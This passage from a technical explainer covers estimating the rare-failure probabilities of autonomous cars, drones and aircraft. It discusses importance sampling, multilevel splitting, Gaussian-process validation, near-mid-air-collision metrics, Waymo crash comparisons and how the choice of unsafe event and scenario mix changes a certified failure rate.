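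The same proposal works badly if the evaluator has overlooked some of the failures. Suppose the car also fails in 0.1% of the other scenarios, which makes the true failure probability 0.199%. She makes only 500 runs in those scenarios, each with a weight of $0.99/0.5=1.98$. There is a 61% chance that none of them fails, in which case her estimate is about 0.1%, half the true value. If one does fail, that run adds 0.198 percentage points and roughly triples the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but this only means that the estimates would average out to the true value if she repeated the whole test many times.

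A good proposal greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the braking car's margin is $3-D$ metres, where $D$ summarises how difficult the conditions are and has a standard normal distribution. If the evaluator draws $D$ with a mean of 3 instead of 0, half of the runs fail. About 85 runs then give the same precision as counting failures in 18,500 runs with the original distribution.

She rarely knows the right shift in advance, but she can use the margins to find it. In the *cross-entropy method*, she makes a batch of runs, keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, fits the proposal to those, and repeats with the new proposal. She uses the margins only to fit the proposal and calculates the final estimate from the verdicts and weights.

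Long runs are difficult because a run's weight is a product of ratios, one for each time step. Each ratio is the true probability of the random disturbance at that step divided by its probability under the proposal. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 14,000. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues address this by training a neural network as the proposal, which chooses the distribution of the next disturbance based on the system's current state.

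Their algorithm improves a set of trajectories by replacing them with ones that better represent failures. A strict pass/fail verdict gives every safe trajectory a value of zero, so training can hardly start. During training, they therefore had to replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep S-shaped curve, which gives near misses a small value. They return to the strict verdict for the estimate. On a simulated pendulum, 200 plain runs were all safe, while the trained proposal produced failures on both sides.

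### Multilevel splitting

Another approach is to break one rare event into several common ones. For the braking car, the evaluator can use margins of 2 m, 1 m and 0 m as a ladder:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The margin is below 2 m | 15.9% |
| It is below 1 m, given that it is below 2 m | 14.3% |
| It is below 0 m, given that it is below 1 m | 5.9% |

The product is 0.135%, the failure probability of the car. Each step is common enough to estimate by counting.

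The evaluator starts with 1,000 ordinary runs, of which about 159 have a margin below 2 m. She discards the other 841 and replaces them with copies of the remaining 159. She varies the conditions of the copies slightly, using a rule that keeps all margins below 2 m and accounts for how likely the conditions are. About 143 of these 1,000 runs have a margin below 1 m. She repeats the procedure with a 1 m threshold, and about 59 of the next 1,000 runs end in a collision. Her estimate of the collision probability is $0.159\times0.143\times0.059\approx0.134\%$.

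This takes at least 2,700 runs. If the copies were independent, the relative standard error would be about 16%, compared with 52% for 2,700 plain runs. In practice, the copies resemble their originals, so the gain is smaller.

The evaluator can fix the share of runs to discard and set each threshold from the margins, instead of choosing the thresholds herself. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) use this adaptive version in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The relative variance then grows with $\log(1/p)$ instead of $1/p$. When the failure rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the variance doubles, whereas with plain sampling it would grow a thousandfold. They applied the method to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that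 standard methods would need. The estimate depends on their model of how other drivers behave.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, restart runs in the middle instead of varying their starting conditions. They copy a surviving run up to the moment when its robustness first fell below the threshold, then simulate the rest with new random noise. They tested a four-second lane change in which the only randomness came from errors in detecting other vehicles, and compared the results with 100,000 plain runs:

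| Traffic rule | 100,000 plain runs | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy method | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.15% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.47% |
| Don't outpace the left lane | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Splitting gave the closest estimates for the first three rules. For the rarest violation, it was the only method to give an estimate above zero, but that estimate was seven times too high. For unnecessary braking, the reported spread over five repetitions was larger than the estimate.

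The comparison with 250 plain runs also overstates the advantage of splitting. The method started with 250 runs and replaced 25 at each stage, so reaching 0.2% takes about 59 stages and nearly 1,500 further simulations, though many of those cover only part of a run. That many plain runs would usually have found a few cases of unnecessary braking. Splitting has a clearer advantage in finding violations of the rarest rule, since plain sampling needs about 20,000 runs to find one.

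The cross-entropy method failed for the rule about holding up traffic. It found more failures at each stage, while its estimate of the probability of failure fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy think its sampling had narrowed to a small set of very unlikely failures.

### When the margin leads the search astray

All these searches rely on the assumption that a run with a lower margin is closer to a real failure. Under the pedestrian rule, every car that stops completely gets the same robustness, so a search can't use robustness to rank those runs. In splitting, this causes what Innes and Ramamoorthy call an extinction, where all remaining runs have the same robustness and the program has no basis for choosing which to keep. In their tests, extinctions happened too often for the rule with the rarest violations when they discarded too few or too many runs per stage.

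The search can also focus on the wrong condition when signals have different units. Rescaling the signals is one remedy, but Corso and colleagues note that it requires knowing their ranges. Another is to compute a separate robustness for each signal and let the program learn which one to reduce.

Splitting works worst when the margin falls steadily towards one kind of failure while a more common kind arises under different conditions. Suppose a car's margin has a mean of 4 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, and the car slides into a collision on a slippery road in 0.003% of runs. In another 0.02% of runs, its network recognises a pedestrian late and the car hits the pedestrian at once. The true failure probability is about 0.023%. If an evaluator starts splitting with 1,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a late recognition. The later stages then concentrate on slippery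 roads, and unless one of them happens to produce a late recognition, she reports about 0.003%. If one of the first 1,000 runs does include a late recognition, that run survives every stage and she reports 0.1% or more. Splitting is unbiased here too, but nearly every individual estimate is far from the true probability.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Sometimes the evaluator has no margin, for example because an object detector either reports the object or doesn't. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) builds a graded quantity from the pass/fail verdicts. It fits a *Gaussian process* to them, a statistical model that interpolates between tested points and is less certain far from them. For each scenario, the model predicts the probability of failure, with an uncertainty. The evaluator can then use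 these predictions to guide her search for failures, as she would use a margin.

In each round, the program chooses three new runs:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, with preference for likely scenarios, to discover unknown failures;
- one near the predicted boundary, where the probability of failure is about 50%, to locate it more exactly;
- one from the region where it predicts failure, in proportion to how likely the scenarios are.

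The program adds the three verdicts to its data and fits the surface again. If the same scenario always gives the same verdict, the final estimate comes from the surface. For two inputs, the program evaluates the surface on a grid of 500 by 500 scenarios and adds up the probabilities of the scenarios predicted to fail. This takes almost no compute, but any error in the surface carries over into the estimate.

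Moss and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, the relative error was between 0.1% and 0.7%. Fitting the same surface to runs chosen on a grid, at random or by other standard schemes gave errors of 17% to 58% on two problems and 0.3% to 10% on the third. They also tried each of the three selection rules alone on one of the problems, with 90 runs. Using only the boundary rule gave an error of 94%, because the program refined one failure region and missed the rest.

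The next test was a simulated agent that must work out its position from noisy observations and stop at a target. The same start can lead to a pass or a failure, so the evaluator must weight the observed verdicts. In the rare case, in which the agent never stops, plain sampling gave a failure probability of 0.041%, while the method produced failures in about 9% of its runs.

The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. Of 999 images, 571 were failures, whereas plain sampling would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Without the correction, the count of failures would have put it at 57%.

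The runway network's true failure probability is unknown, so the accuracy of the 0.58% estimate is untested. The estimate is the probability that the network misses the runway in an image. It doesn't measure the probability of a bad landing, because no aircraft reacted to the network's errors. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution of angles and distances. They report that the work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

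For systems with random outcomes, they give a 99% interval based on the normal approximation. Like the Wald interval, it has zero width if the program finds no failures.

### Locating the edge of the safe region, with a guarantee

The earlier binomial limits don't apply to weighted runs, because a weighted failure no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, restore a guarantee by limiting the weights. They take a set of starting conditions that are safe according to a simplified model, and use a Gaussian process and pass/fail verdicts to learn which part of it is unsafe. They then draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from that part and the rest from the ordinary scenario distribution. No weight can exceed $W=1/(1-\alpha)$, and failures outside the learned region can still appear.

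Let $\bar Z$ be the average weighted verdict over $N$ runs and $\hat V$ its sample variance. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

The middle term shrinks when the evaluator has found the right region, because the weighted verdicts then vary less. The last term is needed for the guarantee to hold for any number of runs.

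In the first test, the simplified model assumed that a car following another could brake at 8 m/s², while the simulated car managed only 3 m/s². The failures formed a thin strip along the edge of the supposedly safe set, and the new limit approached the true failure probability of 0.845% faster than the binomial limit did. The second test used a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, with $\beta$ at one in a million, the new limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit was 1.43%. The learned region had missed some of the failures, which reduces the benefit.

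For small tests, the drawback can outweigh the benefit. With $\alpha=0.15$ and 95% confidence, the last term alone stays above 1% until the evaluator has made about 1,000 runs. With the zero-failure rule, the evaluator can certify a failure rate of at most 1% after 299 runs without a failure.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the boundary to decide whether a trained controller may run an industrial plant. Its graded score combines how often the controller violates its limits, how bad the worst cases are and how quickly it recovers. The method tests conditions where the predicted score is near the threshold, where it is uncertain, and where the plant is likely to operate. In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, it used 152 runs per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for the alternatives. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6%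 for the best competing method.

Jang and colleagues set the safety allowance for a new controller by judging 500 other controllers on fresh scenarios drawn from the operating distribution. They don't calibrate the decision with the boundary runs because those contain far too many rare conditions. They consider 500 scenarios per controller enough, so calibration takes 250,000 plain runs before the method first saves any, and that first saving is about 150 runs.

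## How the choice of unsafe event changes the certified number

An operator who wants to protect pedestrians from an AI-controlled car could reasonably define the unsafe event as contact, or as stopping less than 0.5 m or less than 1 m from the pedestrian. The car's stopping margin has a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m. The table shows how often the car fails under each definition, and how likely it is to complete 299 runs without a failure, which would certify a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence.

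| Specification | Failure probability | Chance of passing the 299-run test |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.135% | 67% |
| At least 0.5 m short | 0.62% | 16% |
| At least 1 m short | 2.28% | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same car and scenarios. The car's true failure probability stays below 1% for any threshold up to 0.67 m, so it meets the tolerance at 0.5 m, although it usually fails the test there. At 1 m it doesn't meet the tolerance.

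Even raising the threshold from 0 to 10 cm increases the failure probability by 38%, from 0.135% to 0.187%. A sensor that reads every distance 10 cm too short has the same effect, so a certificate needs to state both the threshold and how the evaluator measured the distance.

### A threshold can reverse a ranking

How quickly the failure probability changes with the threshold depends on how a car fails. The late-recognition car from an earlier section behaves like the braking car in 98.5% of runs, but in the other 1.5% it recognises the pedestrian late and stops 1 m beyond her position. Another car, the long-stopping car, always recognises her in time but stops on average half a metre farther on than the braking car, with the same spread.

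| Required margin | Braking car | Late-recognition car | Long-stopping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m | 0.02% | 1.5% | 0.13% |
| 0 m (no contact) | 0.13% | 1.6% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 m | 0.62% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 3.7% | 6.7% |

The late-recognition car's failure probability hardly changes as the threshold varies near zero, because most of its failures are a full metre past that point. A flat stretch like this in real data suggests a separate kind of failure.

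The ranking of the last two cars depends on the threshold. The long-stopping car hits the pedestrian less often, but the late-recognition car violates the 1 m threshold less often. An operator who chose 1 m to be cautious and bought the car with the lower failure rate would get the late-recognition car, which hits the pedestrian 2.6 times as often as the other.

A wide unsafe event still has a practical advantage because it happens more often, so its rate takes fewer runs to estimate. Estimating the braking car's contact rate to within a fifth takes about 18,500 runs, while estimating how often it stops less than 1 m short takes about 1,070. To calculate the contact rate from the close-stop rate, the evaluator has to know what share of close stops end in contact. That share is 6% for the braking car, 9% for the long-stopping car and 44% for the late-recognition car.

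### Near mid-air collisions

Aviation has used a wide event of this kind for decades. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, trace these dimensions to 1969 work by a US Federal Aviation Administration study group. The group used pilot-reported distances from about 4,500 near misses in 1968. Vinogradov and colleagues note that the group's method and data would draw criticism today.

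Evaluators count NMACs in simulations instead of collisions for two reasons. First, they can detect an NMAC without knowing the shape of either aircraft, so the simulator can treat both as points (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Second, collisions are rare even in simulation, so counting NMACs gives firmer statistics (*A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems*, 2020). If one NMAC in 40 is a collision, an evaluator needs about 40 times as many simulated encounters to see a given number of collisions as to see the same number of NMACs.

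The usual measure of an avoidance system is its *risk ratio*. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, define it as

$$R=\frac{P(\text{NMAC}\mid\text{with avoidance})}{P(\text{NMAC}\mid\text{without avoidance})}.$$

Underhill and colleagues simulate the same encounters with and without avoidance manoeuvres. They classify each near mid-air collision (NMAC) in the runs with avoidance as *unresolved* if it also happens without avoidance, or *induced* if it happens only because an aircraft manoeuvred. Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters are NMACs without avoidance. With avoidance, 20 of those remain and 5 new ones appear. The risk ratio is 0.25, of which 0.20 is unresolved and 0.05 induced. A system with 25 unresolved NMACs and no induced ones would have the same ratio, so they report the two parts separately. A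 large induced part can mean that the avoidance logic creates a hazard under particular conditions.

Airliners already carry such a system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. The ratios of risk with TCAS to risk without it are therefore about 0.13 and 0.016. These ratios measure improvement, not the probability of failure. A ratio of 0.13 is compatible with many NMACs or very few, depending on how dangerous the encounters would have been without TCAS.

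### Equal NMAC rates, unequal collision risks

To find the collision risk, the evaluator multiplies the NMAC rate by the chance that an NMAC is a collision. Katz and colleagues put this chance below 0.1. Underhill and colleagues take more specific estimates from a report on small drones, which gives 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and between 0.0006 and 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft.

Suppose an avoidance system for crewed aircraft and one for drones are each certified to let at most 1% of encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If both are exactly at the limit, each averages 100 NMACs per 10,000 encounters. Those 100 NMACs include an average of 2.5 collisions for the crewed aircraft and between 0.06 and 0.1 for the drones. The collision risk is therefore 25 to 42 times higher for the crewed aircraft, even though both systems have the same certified number.

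Underhill and colleagues used this conversion to examine a standard for smaller drones from ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards. The standard allows a risk ratio of up to 0.30 when a drone meets a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. For comparison, they simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots watch for each other and turn away about ten seconds after one sees the other. The risk ratios for these pilots ranged from 0.004 to 0.24, so by that measure the drone standard is laxer than even the worst simulated pair. The order changes once the chance of a collision is included:

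| | Risk ratio | Chance that an NMAC is a collision | Collisions per 100,000 encounters that would be NMACs without avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at the ASTM limit | 0.30 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 18 to 30 |
| Two pilots, worst result | 0.24 | 0.025 | 600 |
| Two pilots, best result | 0.004 | 0.025 | 10 |

Underhill and colleagues conclude that drones that meet the standard will be at least as safe in encounters as crewed aircraft are now. But the best simulated pilots did better than the drones, so the conclusion depends on their argument that the simulation overstates how well pilots perform. An algorithm chose the simulated pilots' manoeuvres using the other aircraft's exact position and speed, which a real pilot has to judge by eye.

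The conversion has another weakness. The figures of 0.025 and 0.0006 to 0.001 apply to *unmitigated* encounters, in which nobody tries to avoid anybody. An avoidance system changes how many NMACs occur, but it can also change how close the aircraft come in those that remain. Suppose 1,000 encounters would be NMACs without avoidance, and 25 of them would be collisions. Three systems each leave 300 NMACs and induce none, so all three have a risk ratio of 0.30:

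| NMACs that remain | Collisions | Collisions as a share of the original 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 7.5 on average | 30% |
| Only passes at more than 50 feet vertically | 0 | 0% |
| All the direct hits and 275 wider passes | 25 | 100% |

A system could plausibly err in either direction. A late climb may turn a direct hit into a pass at 80 feet, which is still an NMAC but no longer a collision. A system whose camera has trouble with an aircraft dead ahead, because it hardly moves across the picture, might prevent the wide passes but not the direct hits. The multiplication is accurate only for a system that behaves like the one in the first row. An evaluator can check this by recording the miss distances within the remaining NMACs, or by simulating those encounters again with the aircraft's real shapes.

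The standard dimensions were made for crewed aircraft, and Vinogradov and colleagues point out that they overstate the danger when two drones with wingspans of a metre or less pass each other. They propose setting a separation for each pair of drones by adding up the wingspans, the position errors and the distance each drone can fly between two position reports. *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* instead sets an upper limit on the chance that a near miss is a collision, then looks for the smallest volume that stays within that limit. If every class of aircraft had a volume chosen this way, equal near-miss rates would come closer to meaning equal collision risks, at least when the aircraft take no avoiding action.

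### Injuries, airbags and police reports

On public roads, evaluators usually count crashes per mile instead of unsafe runs, and they have to decide which crashes to include. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers in the same cities for several kinds of crash. These self-reported figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026.

| Unsafe event | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
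|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Police record a serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside its cars. It doesn't include every contact in the comparison. In 41% of the vehicle crashes it reported to the government, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch.

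The two airbag rows differ only in whose airbag opened. The rates imply about 79 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and the Waymo car's own airbag opened in only about 13 of them. Front-to-rear crashes make up 34 of the 79, and the reduction for them is 41%, compared with 95% at intersections. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Many of the remaining airbags may therefore have opened in cars that hit a Waymo from behind. The 95% figure for the Waymo car's own airbag is closer to the risk for Waymo's passengers, while the 82% figure for any vehicle's airbag also reflects the risk to people in other vehicles.

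The choice of event also determines how soon anyone can test the claim. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, they would have about a 5% chance of no crashes of a given type over a distance in which human drivers average three. For serious-injury crashes, which human drivers have at a rate of 0.21 per million miles, that distance is about 14 million miles. Waymo's researchers published comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. At today's benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 27 injury crashes in 7.1 million miles, 11 crashes with an airbag deployment and 1.5 with a serious injury. The first two numbers are large enough for a test, but having no serious-injury crashes would have been weak evidence, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 22% chance of the same result. Over 56.7 million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury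 crashes, and a fleet with the same rate would have had only about a 2% chance of five or fewer.

Waymo's recent Atlanta data also give stronger evidence for some types of crash than for others. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there by the end of March, with 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, both statistically significant. They had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, and the chance of having none at that rate is 30%. By June the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, and the chance was still about 15%. Waymo's table gives the serious-injury difference in Atlanta as −100%, which is much weaker evidence than the smaller difference of −89.5% in Phoenix. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven enough miles to test for a difference.

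### Changing the list of events

Waymo also used to show a comparison of police-reported crashes. In June 2025 it removed this comparison from its data page but kept the results in a public download. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it did this because it wanted the page to focus on the most severe outcomes, and because police data in California systematically omit many crashes that damage only property, which makes the state hard to compare with others. Three months later it announced that it was ending its comparison of all crashes with any damage or injury, because a new federal rule requires companies to report only some kinds of minor crash.

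The definition of an injury crash has changed too. After comments from outsiders, Waymo began in October 2024 to include crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the empty minibike tumbled into the Waymo car's lane. The collision with the car did not injure anyone, but Waymo counts it because human crash statistics would include it.

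These reasons are sensible, and the change to injuries made Waymo's record look worse. But Waymo already had the data when it chose which comparisons to display, so an outside count of the removed event is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises such a count, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with an injury.

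The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, in a small sample. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures come from different periods and methods, so the choice of event may explain only part of the gap. Missing police reports in California would make human drivers look safer than they are and shrink the apparent reduction, but this would explain the difference between San Francisco and Los Angeles only if drivers or police in San Francisco leave more crashes unreported.

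IIHS's count has its own weakness, because the researchers had to judge from written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars met this test, and only 64 of the qualifying crashes involved a driverless Waymo. *Rise of the machines* calls this way of coding crashes unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

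The events on the list don't cover every hazard. In June 2026, Waymo updated the software of all its driverless cars as part of a recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, also mentions changes in how Waymo operates its cars to keep them out of planned construction zones. Driving into a construction zone counts toward Waymo's crash rates only if the car hits something or somebody there.

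### Choosing the specification after the data

Waymo's page contains about 40 comparisons, by event, city and type of crash, with 95% confidence intervals. If none of the differences were real, about two would still look significant. This hardly affects the main results, because the gap between about 3 serious-injury crashes and the benchmark's 58 is far larger than luck could produce. Waymo also says it publishes its benchmarks and methods before its evaluations. When a system barely passes a test, though, the choice among many specifications can decide the outcome.

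Suppose a developer tests a robot against 20 specifications, and the robot's true failure probability is slightly over 1% for each, so it should not get a 1% certificate under any of them. If the verdicts are independent, the robot has about a 64% chance of passing the 299-run test by luck under at least one specification, the same as for the developer who submits 20 failing versions of the software. If the developer publishes only the specification the robot passed, the certificate will look normal, and readers will not be able to tell that the robot was tested against 19 others.

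The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the specifications, as in the earlier case of five signals. This is called the *Bonferroni correction*. With 20 specifications and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.25%. The zero-failure rule then gives $\ln 0.0025/\ln 0.99\approx 596.1$, so 597 runs are enough, about twice the original 299. The evaluator can use the same runs for all 20 specifications. Even 1,000 specifications would need only 986 runs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of specifications. The correction works even if the verdicts are not independent, because the chance of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the separate chances. However, good systems fail the longer test more often. The braking car's chance of passing under the no-contact rule drops from 67% to 45%.

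The true risk is often smaller than 64% because the specifications overlap. With required margins of 0, 0.5 and 1 m, for example, any set of runs that passes at 1 m also passes at 0 m. If the car is too dangerous to be certified even at 0 m (the contact test), its chance of passing at least one of the three tests equals its chance of passing the contact test, which is below 5%.

No correction is necessary if the operator requires the robot to pass all 20 specifications. The evaluator can join them with "and" and test the result as one specification in the usual 299 runs.

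The Bonferroni correction requires a list of candidate specifications made before anyone sees the results. A developer who watches the recordings first can write an exception for whatever went wrong, such as "unless the pedestrian comes out of deep shadow". Nobody knows how many such exceptions she would have considered if the runs had gone differently, so the number to divide by is unknown. She can still use what she has learned, but she has to test the new specification on fresh runs. If she explores freely in 100 runs, settles on one specification and then makes 299 new runs without a failure, the ordinary certificate is valid.

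### Moving the threshold to fit the runs

One kind of choice made after seeing the data leaves the bound valid. Suppose the operator required a margin of 1 m, and the smallest of the braking car's 299 margins is 0.17 m, so the car has failed the test. The evaluator can lower the threshold to 0.17 m and state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will stop closer than that. This follows from the result on the smallest of 299 margins in an earlier section.

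The 20 specifications gave 20 chances for a lucky pass, whereas lowering the threshold to meet the worst run adds none. But the lowered threshold may no longer express the requirement. If the operator asked for 1 m because brakes wear and sensors drift, a car that stops 0.17 m short has already used most of that margin in the test. If the worst run had been a collision, the bound would still be valid, but the threshold would allow the car to overshoot, which nobody would call a safety requirement. The evaluator can report the level she found, as long as she also reports that the car failed at 1 m.

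### The failure rate at every threshold

Instead of defending one threshold, the evaluator can publish the failure rate at all of them. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a run's margin is below $c$, and let $\hat F(c)$ be the share of the $n$ recorded runs below $c$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves:

$$P\Bigl(\sup_c\bigl|\hat F(c)-F(c)\bigr|>t\Bigr)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

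Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $t=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 0.043 for 1,000 runs. The evaluator therefore draws a band extending 4.3 percentage points above and below the observed curve. With 95% confidence, the true curve lies inside the band at every threshold at once, so a reader can pick a threshold after seeing the curve and the limits there are still valid. The inequality holds for any distribution of margins, provided the runs are independent draws from one scenario distribution.

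The band is the same width everywhere, which makes it poor for rare failures. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the braking car has 1 margin below 0 m, 6 below 0.5 m and 23 below 1 m, close to what one would expect. The evaluator can calculate an upper limit in three ways:

| Required margin | Observed failure rate | One threshold, fixed in advance | These three thresholds, fixed in advance | Any threshold (upper edge of the band) |
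|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.60% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 m | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 m | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

The two columns for thresholds fixed in advance use the Clopper–Pearson limit. The second column covers three thresholds, so its permitted error is divided by three, which raises the limits only slightly. Covering every possible threshold with the band raises the limit on contact to more than nine times its original value. Even a car with no contacts in 1,000 runs could not get a 1% certificate this way.

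Where failures are common, the band is not much wider than an ordinary interval for one threshold. At a margin that half of the runs fall below, the ordinary 95% interval extends about 3.1 points in each direction, and the band is only about 40% wider. The full curve is therefore more useful for showing how the failure rate changes with the threshold than for certifying a small rate. For the certificate, it is better for the operator to name a few thresholds before the test, such as contact, 0.5 m and 1 m, and for the evaluator to report all of them, including those at which the car fails.

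## How scenarios, exposure and the reference driver change the certified number

Once the operator has defined the unsafe event, the failure probability still depends on the mix of scenarios and the length of a run. Under some rules, it also depends on whether a human driver could have avoided the same collision.

### The mix of easy and hard scenarios

An earlier section described a car that fails in 5% of runs on wet roads and 0.1% on dry ones. If $w$ is the share of runs on wet roads, its failure probability is

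$$p(w)=0.05\,w+0.001\,(1-w)=0.001+0.049\,w .$$

The car meets a tolerance of 1% as long as no more than 18.4% of runs are on wet roads. A second car fails in 2% of wet runs and 0.6% of dry ones:

| Share of wet runs | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.74% |
| 20% | 1.08% | 0.88% |
| 40% | 2.06% | 1.16% |

The ranking changes at a wet share of 14.3%, so evaluators in a dry city and a rainy city could rank the two cars differently and both be right for their own cities.

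The mix also affects which faults a developer repairs first. If only 1% of test runs are wet, halving the first car's failure rate on wet roads lowers its overall failure rate by 0.025 percentage points, while halving the rate on dry roads lowers it by 0.05. The developer can therefore improve the overall rate more by working on dry roads, although the car fails fifty times as often on wet ones.

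An evaluator can remove this dependence by testing each type of road separately. If the car completes 299 wet runs and 299 dry runs without a failure, she can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1% on each, and so under any mix of the two. She doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because the car must pass both. The first car would almost certainly fail the wet test, but it has a 17% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure when 10% of them are wet.

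Separate limits are useful even when a car can't meet the tolerance everywhere. Suppose 1,000 runs of each type give 50 failures on wet roads and one on dry roads. If the evaluator divides the permitted error of 5% equally between the two limits, the limit is 6.5% for wet roads and 0.56% for dry roads. With 10% wet roads, the combined limit is $0.1\times6.5\%+0.9\times0.56\%\approx1.2\%$, and with 40% it is 2.9%. When the weather changes, she can recalculate the combined limit from the new share of wet roads without doing more runs.

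This works only if the wet runs in the test resemble wet runs in use. If the test had drizzle and the streets have standing water, the 6.5% limit no longer applies. Finer categories help, but each one needs its own runs, so 20 categories would take 5,980 failure-free runs.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *microscopic risk*, the risk in a single scenario, from *macroscopic risk*, the average risk that a technology poses to society, and argues that safety validation has to consider both. A single certificate for a mix of scenarios covers only the average risk.

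### The operational design domain

A company can also keep the car off wet roads. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to run its *operational design domain*. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer has to describe under draft new UN rules: geographic limits, types and conditions of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.

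Excluding wet roads lowers the first car's failure probability from 0.59% to 0.1% without changing how it drives. But the car must recognise wet roads and refuse to drive on them. If it misses one wet run in ten, about 1.1% of the runs it makes are still wet, and its failure probability is 0.15%.

A domain lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs, so it can't replace the scenario distribution in a certificate. For example, the domain "dry and wet roads" is the same whether 10% or 40% of runs are wet.

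Experts usually define the domain early in development. They have to give the range of each parameter and also say how the parameters depend on one another, which is harder. Suppose a car has driven slowly in heavy rain and fast on dry roads. If its domain only gives separate ranges for speed and rainfall, the domain also includes driving fast in heavy rain, which the car has never done.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. They place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ around each recorded condition $x_i$. It equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition $x$, they combine all these functions into

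$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

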